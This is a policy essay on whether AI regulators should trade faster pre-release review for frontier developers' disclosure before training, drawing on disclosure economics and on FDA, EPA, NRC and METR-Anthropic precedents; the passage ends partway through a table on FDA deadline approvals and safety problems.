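# Would faster approval in return for early disclosure make AI safer?

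## How early disclosure would be exchanged for faster review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few companies train one, because training takes months and costs more than most firms can afford. In the United States, these companies choose whether to let the government test a model before release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that they can withdraw from this testing at any time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that does the testing, has a budget of $15 million. A regulator in that position might offer to review a finished model faster if the developer voluntarily described it before training. The terms would determine whether this gave the public better or weaker oversight.

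Suppose a developer plans to train a model from March to June. In January it files a document with the regulator, giving the computing power it expects to use, say 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of a training run's size). The document describes the training data, including whether they contain biological sequences, and states what the developer expects the model to be able to do and how close that comes to any danger threshold. It also includes a test plan, which names the teams who will examine the model and the number of weeks they will have. The developer commits to stopping conditions, meaning test results that would make it halt the run. Most of these items appear in a list in Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, which starts from the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies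 made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Belfield adds the location and ownership of the computing cluster and the steps taken to secure it, and argues that the filing takes little work because a company must already have all this information to plan the run.

When the model is ready in July, the developer gets a 45-day review instead of the ordinary 90 days because it filed in January. The regulator has given up half its review time, and it promised to do so before anyone had seen the model. Another developer may wait longer because reviewers are working on this model first. If the scheme includes release by default, a rule that lets a product go out when the reviewer misses the deadline, the regulator can no longer hold a model back just by not finishing its review.

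This bargain can contain three separate changes, which don't always come together: earlier information, a shorter review, and a lower evidence standard (the amount and kind of proof a regulator requires before release). Suppose the regulator normally spends 45 days of the 90-day review on preparation, such as finding specialists and building tests, and the other 45 on testing. With notice in January, it can prepare while the model trains, so a 45-day review still allows the full 45 days of testing. Now suppose that preparation takes only 20 days and testing takes 70. The same 45-day review cuts 25 days of testing, which lowers the evidence standard even though nobody has changed a rule. Belfield claims only that government institutes can keep staff free if they know when training will end, which might speed up evaluation. The case for the exchange depends heavily on how many days this would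 save, which is an empirical question. It is therefore useful to compare existing programmes, in both medicine and AI, by which of the three changes they contain.

### Proposals that come close

Searches of the web and research archives found no proposal that offers developers a faster AI review in return for disclosure before training, though faster review and early disclosure each exist separately.

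The closest design is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would need a permit from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration before starting. Its application would contain a full description of the model and its data, a training timeline, forecasts of the model's abilities at several points during training, safety measures, and evidence that the data centres are secure. This is nearly complete disclosure before training, but it is compulsory. The scheme deals with speed only in minor ways. The developer and the agency may negotiate a timetable around the developer's preferred release date, and a developer that misses agreed dates may get its final certificate later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise starts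 by requiring notice of planned training runs. This requirement could grow to include a risk assessment and eventually approval before training.

Writers who offer developers something in return for openness offer legal protection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from what they report, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. The companies' own proposals do not exchange faster review for early disclosure either. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for a fixed deadline with release by default, but does not tie it to early disclosure. A framework from Anthropic (2026) combines compulsory testing and disclosure with options for blocking dangerous models.

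### What a developer can know before training

An early filing can be only as useful as what the developer knows when writing it. The developer does know its training plan, and a regulator can check that plan for consistency. By a standard approximation, the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word-pieces in the training text). A run of 10²⁷ operations on a model with 2 trillion parameters therefore implies about 83 trillion tokens. If the filing describes a dataset a tenth of that size, the regulator has reason to ask about the mismatch. If the same run is spread over four months, it needs about 10²⁰ operations a second, and the regulator can compare that rate with the declared size of the cluster. Belfield recommends cross-checking duration, computing power, data and expected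 capability in this way.

The next most predictable quantity is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It tends to follow a scaling law of this form:

L(p, d) = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The developer trains many small models, estimates the other constants from them, and uses the formula to predict the loss of the large one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the curve on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They could not estimate the curve reliably when they tried 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 it was accurate. Even then, they warn, small errors compound when the curve is extended to larger models. A regulator who receives the forecast without the experiments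 behind it has little means of telling whether it was made carefully.

But a regulator mainly needs to know whether a model can help someone write malware or culture a pathogen, and particular abilities are much harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study and reports smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or stayed flat and then jumped. The jumps are a particular problem for safety because tests on small models don't reveal them in advance. The tasks were ordinary benchmarks and the models were much smaller than today's, so the 39% figure can't be applied to dangerous abilities. Still, given these results, it is up to the developer to show that a given ability is predictable.

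However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts for one family of models on one benchmark were useful when they drew on models within about a factor of 100 of the target's computing power, and unreliable when only smaller models were available. If a similar limit holds at the frontier, the imaginary developer needs results from models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which an established company has from its last generation but a newcomer may not.

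All of these forecasts concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which this later training changed performance substantially with no change in pre-training computing power. A developer may not have settled the details of this later training in January. Caputo (2025) observes that progress through sheer scale had made frontier AI relatively transparent to regulators, who could track the chips and the energy. Regulators can learn less from tracking these as more of a model's ability comes from sources other than scale.

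An honest filing could miss a model's main risk. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills, but according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company did not train it on security tasks. The skills grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A January description of the training data would have listed nothing about security, so a reviewer who prepared only for the dangers in the filing would not have been ready to assess the model's hacking skills.

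Forecasts improve once training is under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that forecasts a model's performance using its accuracy earlier in training. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional scaling law. This is a reason to have developers update their disclosures during training rather than file once in January. *Certified Safe* describes a version of this in which the developer gives a tolerance range with each forecast and adjusts it as training goes on. A company risks a pause or closer scrutiny if it forecasts too low, and pays for unnecessary safety measures if it forecasts too high.

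### How the FDA approves drugs

In 2026, before the White House issued Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI, the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett said that AI models that might create vulnerabilities should be released to the public after they have been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also a natural comparison because it has run faster routes to market for decades, and researchers have tracked what happened to the products.

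*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines the FDA's kind of oversight as required testing combined with a veto. A firm tests a new molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, while Phase II and III trials examine safety and efficacy in patients. The firm then submits a massive dossier, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the FDA ordinarily requires an adequate and well-controlled trial that shows a statistically significant difference between patients who took the drug and those who did not. The law sets no minimum size for the benefit. After approval, the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects and can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

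Every drug studied in people in the United States must first have Investigational New Drug status, so the FDA knows about the product and its trials years before the application arrives. Drug firms must make this basic early disclosure to do the research at all and get no reward for it, which counts against the proposed exchange. The expedited programmes add closer contact, a quicker decision or a different kind of proof. Kantor and Haga (2021) describe four of these programmes in *The Potential Benefit of Expedited Development and Approval Programs in Precision Medicine*.

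| Programme | What the FDA offers | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Regular meetings and guidance during development, meant to shorten the trials | Earlier contact |
| Priority review | A target of 6 months for the review, against 10 for a standard one | Shorter review |
| Accelerated approval | Approval on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for longer life | Evidence standard |
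| Breakthrough therapy | Since 2012, intensive guidance throughout development, also meant to shorten the trials | Earlier contact |

The distinctions in the last column are less clear in practice. Guidance that shortens a trial may remove evidence or only wasted effort. Accelerated approval usually requires the firm to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to check whether patients benefit, and these trials often run late. The programmes also overlap. Of the 250 new drugs that Kantor and Haga studied, approved between 2011 and 2017, 133 had priority review and 32 had accelerated approval. The average drug held 1.61 designations if one counts orphan status, a package of financial incentives for rare-disease drugs. When a drug with three designations later turns out to be harmful, it is hard to tell which one allowed the problem to go unnoticed.

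The evidence standard can also change even if the deadline doesn't. Wang and colleagues report that more than 80% of approvals in 1995–1997 were based on at least two pivotal trials (the main studies behind an application), compared with only about half in 2015–2017. Over the same period, the share based solely on trials with no comparison group rose from about 4% to 17%.

### What would count as safer

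Exchanging early disclosure for faster review would make AI safer if it reduced the number or severity of harms after release, or if it revealed faults sooner, ideally while the developer could still fix them cheaply. Both are hard to observe directly. Studies of medicine mostly count postmarket safety events, meaning new warnings, safety notices, recalls and withdrawals after a product goes on sale.

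A count of warnings depends on both how many faults a product has and what share of them people find. If one drug has ten hidden faults and doctors discover four, while another has five and they discover all five, the safer drug has more warnings. The expedited programmes make the count harder to interpret because they move research from before approval to after it, and safety studies after approval are one source of warnings. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that expedited drugs have more safety events than others. That could be due to hasty approval, closer monitoring afterwards, or both.

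Low counts of safety problems are also hard to interpret. Kantor and Haga found only two safety-related withdrawals and three label changes or safety alerts among their 250 drugs, which gives little support for any conclusion about speed. Neither of the withdrawn drugs had come through an expedited programme. Kantor and Haga suggest that the approvals may have been too recent for problems to show, or the approved uses too narrow. Their method may also have lowered the count, since they looked for label changes partly through Google searches on the manufacturers.

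Incident counts are harder to interpret for AI because much of the information comes from the developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems may work better when those who report share an interest in doing so, or receive legal protection or another incentive. An exchange that made developers more forthcoming could therefore raise the number of reported incidents even as models got safer, while a scheme that frightened them into silence would look successful because fewer incidents were reported. Severity and timing help distinguish these cases. Many minor faults reported within weeks of release suggest good monitoring, while a serious one that emerges after two years suggests that the review missed something. The harms that are hardest to hide, such as deaths or a major cyberattack, are the most reliable measure, but they are rare enough that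 a small programme could run for years without one by luck alone.

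## Who would accept the offer, and what they would reveal

A developer that receives the offer must decide whether to file and how much to reveal. Economists have studied similar decisions since the early 1980s, mostly those of sellers choosing what to tell buyers. Their models show when a regulator could learn something even from developers that decline the offer.

### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reach much the same result. A seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost will do so even if the product is mediocre, because buyers would otherwise assume it is worse.

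Suppose four developers each know how dangerous their planned model is, and the models' danger scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40. If nobody discloses, the regulator has to treat every model as average, at 25. The developers with 10 and 20 do better by disclosing. Once they have, the regulator knows that the other two average 35, so the developer with 30 has a reason to disclose as well. The regulator can then infer the last developer's score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that developers have the information and can prove it easily, that the regulator is suspicious of silence, and that silence has consequences. All of these conditions are doubtful for frontier AI.

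Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops when some firms may have nothing to disclose. Suppose the example also includes four developers that have made no forecast, and whose models also average 25. The developers with 40 and 30 can now hide among them. The six silent developers average about 28, so the regulator will treat even the model with 30 as slightly safer than it is. Similarly, dangerous abilities are hard to predict before a training run, so a developer can plausibly say that it doesn't know what its model will be able to do, and it could even choose not to find out. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a duty to disclose test results can discourage a seller from testing at all. A regulator that reacts harshly to alarming forecasts may likewise discourage developers from making them.

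In Milgrom's model, a seller can leave things out but can't lie. Part of a pre-training filing nearly meets that condition, because the regulator can compare the declared computing power with the size of the cluster. But the regulator can't check a forecast of the model's hacking skills until the model exists. A developer could file a low forecast and, if the model turned out stronger, blame the limits of forecasting methods.

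The regulator also has to draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with bad scores often withheld them, and the other players were too optimistic about the scores they hadn't seen. Professional reviewers may be warier, but they also have to justify their suspicions to the company and perhaps to a minister.

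Outsiders can learn little about a model from a company's refusal to have it tested, as long as the company could plausibly have diplomatic, commercial or practical reasons to refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Ruberry describes a fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. If silence were always bad news, people in Britain should instead have concluded that the model was dangerous.

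### Leniency, and how approval changes testing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers firms that have already broken the law. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $1 million and inspectors find one violation in ten. A violator who stays silent then expects to pay $100,000. If the agency settles for slightly less with anyone who comes forward, violators have a reason to report themselves. The expected cost of breaking the law hardly changes, and the agency no longer has to look for the firms that reported. But firms accept the settlement only because inspectors might otherwise catch them. If inspectors found one violation in a thousand, no firm would pay more than $1,000 to settle.

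A voluntary AI scheme can't reward disclosure by reducing a penalty, because a developer that doesn't describe its model in January has broken no rule. The regulator must offer a faster review instead. Leniency reduces the punishment for something that has already happened, whereas a faster review may reduce the scrutiny of a product that is not yet on the market.

The prospect of a review also makes firms test more, because a regulator probably wants more evidence than a firm would need before a launch. Carpenter and Ezell draw here on a group of models that includes Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) and Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). Firms also think about their next product. Drug companies earn more from new drugs than from old ones, and a good reputation with the regulator can raise the chance of approval and shorten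 the expected wait. So drug companies already get somewhat faster approval in return for good conduct, without a formal exchange.

Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. A firm will therefore value a shorter review much more if it also means fewer experiments, and will probably push for that. This isn't necessarily bad for the public, according to economic theory. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a firm pays for as long as it gathers evidence, and if research is expensive enough, society does best by leaving the decision to the firm. For a frontier model, much of the expense of more testing probably comes from the delay, which the regulator would be offering to reduce.

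In these models, the regulator can see the firm testing. That is roughly true of drug trials, which involve hospitals, patients and a registered product. An AI developer can test a model privately as often as it likes and report the best result. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a test once, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A filing made before training would help, because the developer would have to name its tests and the number of attempts before seeing any results. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason. Committing to tests in advance may be the most dependable benefit of early disclosure, since it doesn't require the developer to forecast anything.

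### Which developers would join

The main risk to a developer is that the regulator will find something in the filing that leads it to restrict the model. As a rough rule, the developer joins if

days saved × value of a day > added chance of a restriction × loss from a restriction

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each day of earlier release is worth $10 million to a firm and a restriction would cost it $500 million. Disclosure raises the chance of a restriction by 2 percentage points for a firm with a safe model and by 20 points for a firm with a risky one. The safe firm then expects to lose $10 million by disclosing, so it will join if it saves more than one day. The risky firm expects to lose $100 million, so it will join only if it saves more than ten days. An offer of 5 days, worth $50 million, therefore attracts only the safe firm, while an offer of 20 days, worth $200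 million, attracts both.

It isn't clear that a regulator should want both the safer and the riskier firm to accept. With the 5-day offer, it can sort the firms before reading any filings. A firm that refuses is probably risky, so the regulator can assign its best reviewers to that firm's model, provided it has the power to review it. But it gets documents only from the safer firm. With the 20-day offer, it gets the risky firm's documents too, but it can no longer tell the firms apart by who accepted, and it loses 20 days of scrutiny on the model that needed it most.

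The offer can also easily fail to separate safe firms from risky ones. A risky firm in a close race might value a day at $30 million and accept four days. A safe newcomer that would earn only $1 million from an extra day would want more than ten. If the safe firm expects a leak of trade secrets from its filing to cost it $60 million on average, it needs more than seven days, and nobody would accept the 5-day offer. A regulator that treated every refusal as a sign of danger would then penalise firms for being small or protecting trade secrets.

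### What early notice is worth

Whether the 20-day offer is a good deal depends on how much the early documents help reviewers find faults. A simple model of this, again with invented numbers, is

chance of finding a fault = 1 − exp(−λ(T + ρE))

Here T is the number of days reviewers spend on the finished model, and E is the number of days of early notice. λ is the rate at which reviewers find faults. With λ = 0.05, they find about 5% of the remaining faults each day. ρ is the value of a day of early notice relative to a day of review.

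Suppose the ordinary review lasts 30 days, the same as the early-access window in the United States, and reviewers with no early notice find a given fault 78% of the time. The regulator then cuts the review to 10 days in return for 90 days' notice. If ρ is 0.1, the notice is worth 9 review days, for a total of 19, and the chance of finding the fault falls to 61%. If ρ is 0.3, the notice is worth 27 review days, for a total of 37, and the chance rises to 84%. The regulator breaks even when ρ is 20/90, or about 0.22, because the 90 days' notice then makes up for the 20 review days it gave up, whatever the value of λ.

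We can combine the two examples. Suppose that 2 out of 100 models from the safe firm and 20 out of 100 from the risky firm have a serious fault. A firm that doesn't join gets the ordinary 30-day review.

| Offer | Who joins | Faults missed if ρ = 0.1 | Faults missed if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | Nobody | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 days saved | Safe firm | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 20 days saved | Both firms | 8.5 | 3.5 |

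The small offer changes little, because it attracts the firm that had few faults to find. Depending on ρ, the large offer either increases the number of missed faults by nearly three quarters or cuts it by more than a quarter. The large offer is therefore much riskier than the small one for a regulator that doesn't know ρ.

ρ may be low, because reviewers can do little before training ends except prepare. If preparation takes up 8 days of an ordinary 30-day review, early notice can replace at most those 8 days, however long the notice is. A 10-day review would then be equivalent to 18 ordinary days, and reviewers would find the fault 59% of the time. For the 10-day review to match the ordinary one, preparation would have to take up 20 of the 30 days, unless the notice also let reviewers build tests they would never otherwise have had time for. That possibility is the best argument for a high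 ρ, particularly for an agency with few staff.

The value of a day's earlier notice also depends on how candid the firm is. The risky firm has the most to lose from an honest filing, so its notice may be the least useful. A filing that led reviewers to look for the wrong danger could even make ρ negative.

### Companies that report their own pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded voluntary disclosure since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can have the punitive part of its fine reduced. The reduction is 100% if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or similar programme, and 75% otherwise. The EPA can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that did serious harm.

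Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor by comparison, and many involved reporting or record-keeping. This fits the participation rule, since a company has least to lose by disclosing a minor violation. The comparison can't show how many serious violations companies found but didn't disclose, and the policy's exclusions must account for some of the difference. Still, an AI regulator should similarly expect filings with plenty of detail about data centres and schedules, and much less about the model abilities that worry the developer's own staff.

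Toffel and Short (2011) report more encouraging results in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. After companies disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves, regulators moved inspections away from them, and the companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter scrutiny was justified. The two studies are compatible, because a company that reports only a trivial violation may still be putting its affairs in order. In that case the regulator learns more from the company's decision to come forward than from what it reported, much as it would with the 5-day offer.

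But *Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier paper by the same pair, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves when regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. So the reports were legally voluntary but came partly from firms that felt watched, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument would suggest. The EPA can also relax its scrutiny at fairly low risk, because it can inspect a factory again the next year. An AI regulator that shortens its only review before release has less chance to correct a mistake, and almost none if the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can then run the model.

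### Talking to the nuclear regulator before applying

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to the exchange, because its early contact is voluntary and partly meant to save time. A company that plans to build a reactor can spend years talking to NRC staff before it applies for permission. It can hold meetings, send draft papers and submit topical reports, which each cover one subject, such as a type of fuel or a method of modeling accidents. If the staff approve a topical report, the company can cite it in the application, and the staff don't have to review that subject from the beginning. NRC staff have told developers that thorough early engagement can shorten the review schedule, though they don't promise a fixed number of days. The NRC generally charges companies by the hour for this work, so early contact helps to pay for the reviewers it requires.

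The results vary a good deal:

| Company | Early contact began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale | 2008 | Staff accepted its application for a complete design in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, about 41 months later |
| Kairos Power | 2018 | NRC accepted its application for a test reactor in November 2021 and issued a construction permit in December 2023, about 25 months later |
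| Oklo | 2016 | Company applied in March 2020, and the NRC denied the application in January 2022 |

These times can't show how much time early contact saved. NuScale wanted approval of a complete design, while Kairos wanted permission to start building a small test reactor, which requires less detail. There is also no comparison group of similar companies that applied without talking to the staff first. Later reviews have been faster. The staff reviewed TerraPower's application to build a reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, from May 2024 to December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule. But a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, so early contact was not the only possible reason for the faster review.

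Oklo's case is reassuring in one respect, because early contact didn't oblige the regulator to accept weaker evidence. The NRC had been in contact with Oklo for more than three years before the company applied, but it still rejected the application because Oklo hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and the safety systems.

An approved topical report can bring ρ in the detection formula close to 1 for its subject, because the staff have completed part of the review early. They can do this because a reactor design exists on paper years before anyone builds it. An untrained model has no equivalent, but some things stay the same from one model to the next, such as the developer's security arrangements or its method of testing for biological risks. A regulator could review these in advance and then spend the shortened review on the model itself, which seems a better use of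 early notice than studying forecasts.

### What Anthropic showed METR

In 2026, Anthropic made an unusually full voluntary disclosure to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and has no power over Anthropic's releases. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes interviews with staff, measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR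 neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves.

A regulator would want forecasts about a future model in a pre-training filing, and METR had no faster review to offer in return for them. Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable and mentions that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A regulator that offers faster review for early disclosure might therefore be rewarding some developers for information they would have given anyway.

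In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. The private version, as Brinsa describes it, put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but left readers too confident that the true factor was below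 2. A regulator that accepts a summary without the underlying data could be misled in the same way.

METR published its main findings on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they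 covered.

Competition of this kind also stops unravelling. Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* that when disclosure can hurt a firm, for instance by helping its rivals, outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or a valuable secret. An evaluator who has seen everything can partly solve this problem. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and Anthropic broadly agreed with them, which suggests the redactions protected secrets more than the company's reputation. It is also unclear whether the main finding was bad news for Anthropic. News that research is moving twice as fast may worry a regulator and please an investor, whereas disclosure theory usually assumes that everyone agrees on which news is bad.

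The more serious problem for the proposed exchange is what Anthropic considers confidential. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Those are also the most basic items in a pre-training filing and the easiest for a regulator to check. If developers had to publish their filings, they would probably disclose very little, so the regulator would have to keep the filings confidential, and the public would have to trust the regulator's account of them.

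The terms of access can make that trust more or less reasonable. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In October it had announced terms that limit its redactions more tightly for a team of six METR researchers, who get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

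An evaluator that relies on volunteers has to keep them willing. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot with several companies, that its need for strong working relationships with them affected the design of the process. One result was that it offered participants a "silent exit option". If a company can leave without anyone announcing it, the public can't draw any conclusion from its absence. A regulator that had to attract volunteers would be under similar pressure, which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

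A dispute in Britain has tested how much confidential material a company will share with a public body. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of the METR report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may be a reason not to publish something but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

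The exchange would rely on the same argument. Drug regulators routinely hold companies' trade secrets, and an AI regulator could offer similar legal protection, with penalties for officials who leak. But the developer decides whether to believe the promise. In the participation example, an expected loss of $60 million from leaks made even the safe firm refuse a 5-day offer. A regulator that made a more generous offer to compensate would have to give up more of its review.

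## Review deadlines for new drugs

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised quicker decisions. The proposed exchange can include a shorter review, a lower evidence standard and earlier disclosure. The act made only the first of these changes, so it is the best case for studying the effects of speed alone.

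### Fees in return for speed

From the 1970s, the FDA's critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Until the Act, the agency faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

Since 1992 companies have generally paid a fee with each application. Under the original law they also paid yearly fees for factories and for drugs already on sale. A drug gets priority review, with a target of 6 months from the application's arrival, if no satisfactory treatment exists or if it would be a significant improvement. The target for other drugs was 12 months until Congress renewed the Act in 1997, and is now 10. The agency promises to meet these targets for nine applications in ten.

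The FDA can meet its target either by approving the drug or by sending the company a letter that lists what is wrong with the application. The company can then fix the problems and apply again, which starts a new review period, so the average time to approval can be much longer than the target.

If the FDA misses the date, the review continues and the drug stays off the market. No law compels the agency to be on time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but its budget gives it a reason to be. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that a poor record could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars for staff. Reviewers have less reason to hurry once the date has passed, because a late application no longer counts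 towards the year's target. The public stays protected while a late review continues, but would lose that protection under some AI proposals, which allow release by default if the reviewer misses the deadline. When the law passed, critics worried that an agency that depended on companies for its funds would have a conflict of interest, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts.

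Hiring can shorten a review without reducing scrutiny, because an application spends part of its time waiting for a reviewer. Suppose an agency receives 10 applications a month, and each needs two months of one reviewer's time. Twenty reviewers can keep up, but if 100 applications have already piled up, a new one waits 10 months before anyone opens it. Ten more reviewers would clear the backlog in 20 months, and every application would still get two months of work. If the agency had a new deadline but no new staff, it would eventually have to spend less than two months on each application.

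The FDA got both the deadline and the staff. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. According to the medical news service MDedge, Jonathan Darrow and colleagues found that approval times fell from more than 3 years in 1983 to less than 1 year in 2017, but the total time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about 8 years. The earlier stages must have grown longer. Darrow and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether the total would have risen without the faster programmes.

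### Approvals in the last two months

Carpenter and colleagues studied how the deadlines changed the timing of decisions on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the 6-month target, approval was about eight times as likely in month 6 as in month 4, and by month 8 the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Priority drugs submitted before the Act show no such peak. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 while the target was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened it to 10. It is hard to explain a shift of exactly two months by anything other than the deadline.

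Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already studied with two medical researchers whether these last-minute approvals were less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved earlier in the review or after the deadline, and reported the results as odds ratios. If companies withdrew 2 in 100 of the other drugs for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about 10 in 100 of the last-minute ones.

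FDA staff members Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple disputed the paper's data in a letter to the same journal, and Carpenter and his colleagues answered with a corrected analysis. Twelve years later, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reviewed the argument and still listed the FDA letter as evidence that the original findings were not robust. Because so few drugs are withdrawn, correcting a handful of entries can change the odds ratio substantially.

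The 2012 study covered a longer period, with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It also controlled for more factors: the disease, priority status, the year, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. In this table, the ranges for the 2012 study are calculated from its standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio in the 2008 paper (95% range) | Odds ratio in the 2012 study (95% range) |
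|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

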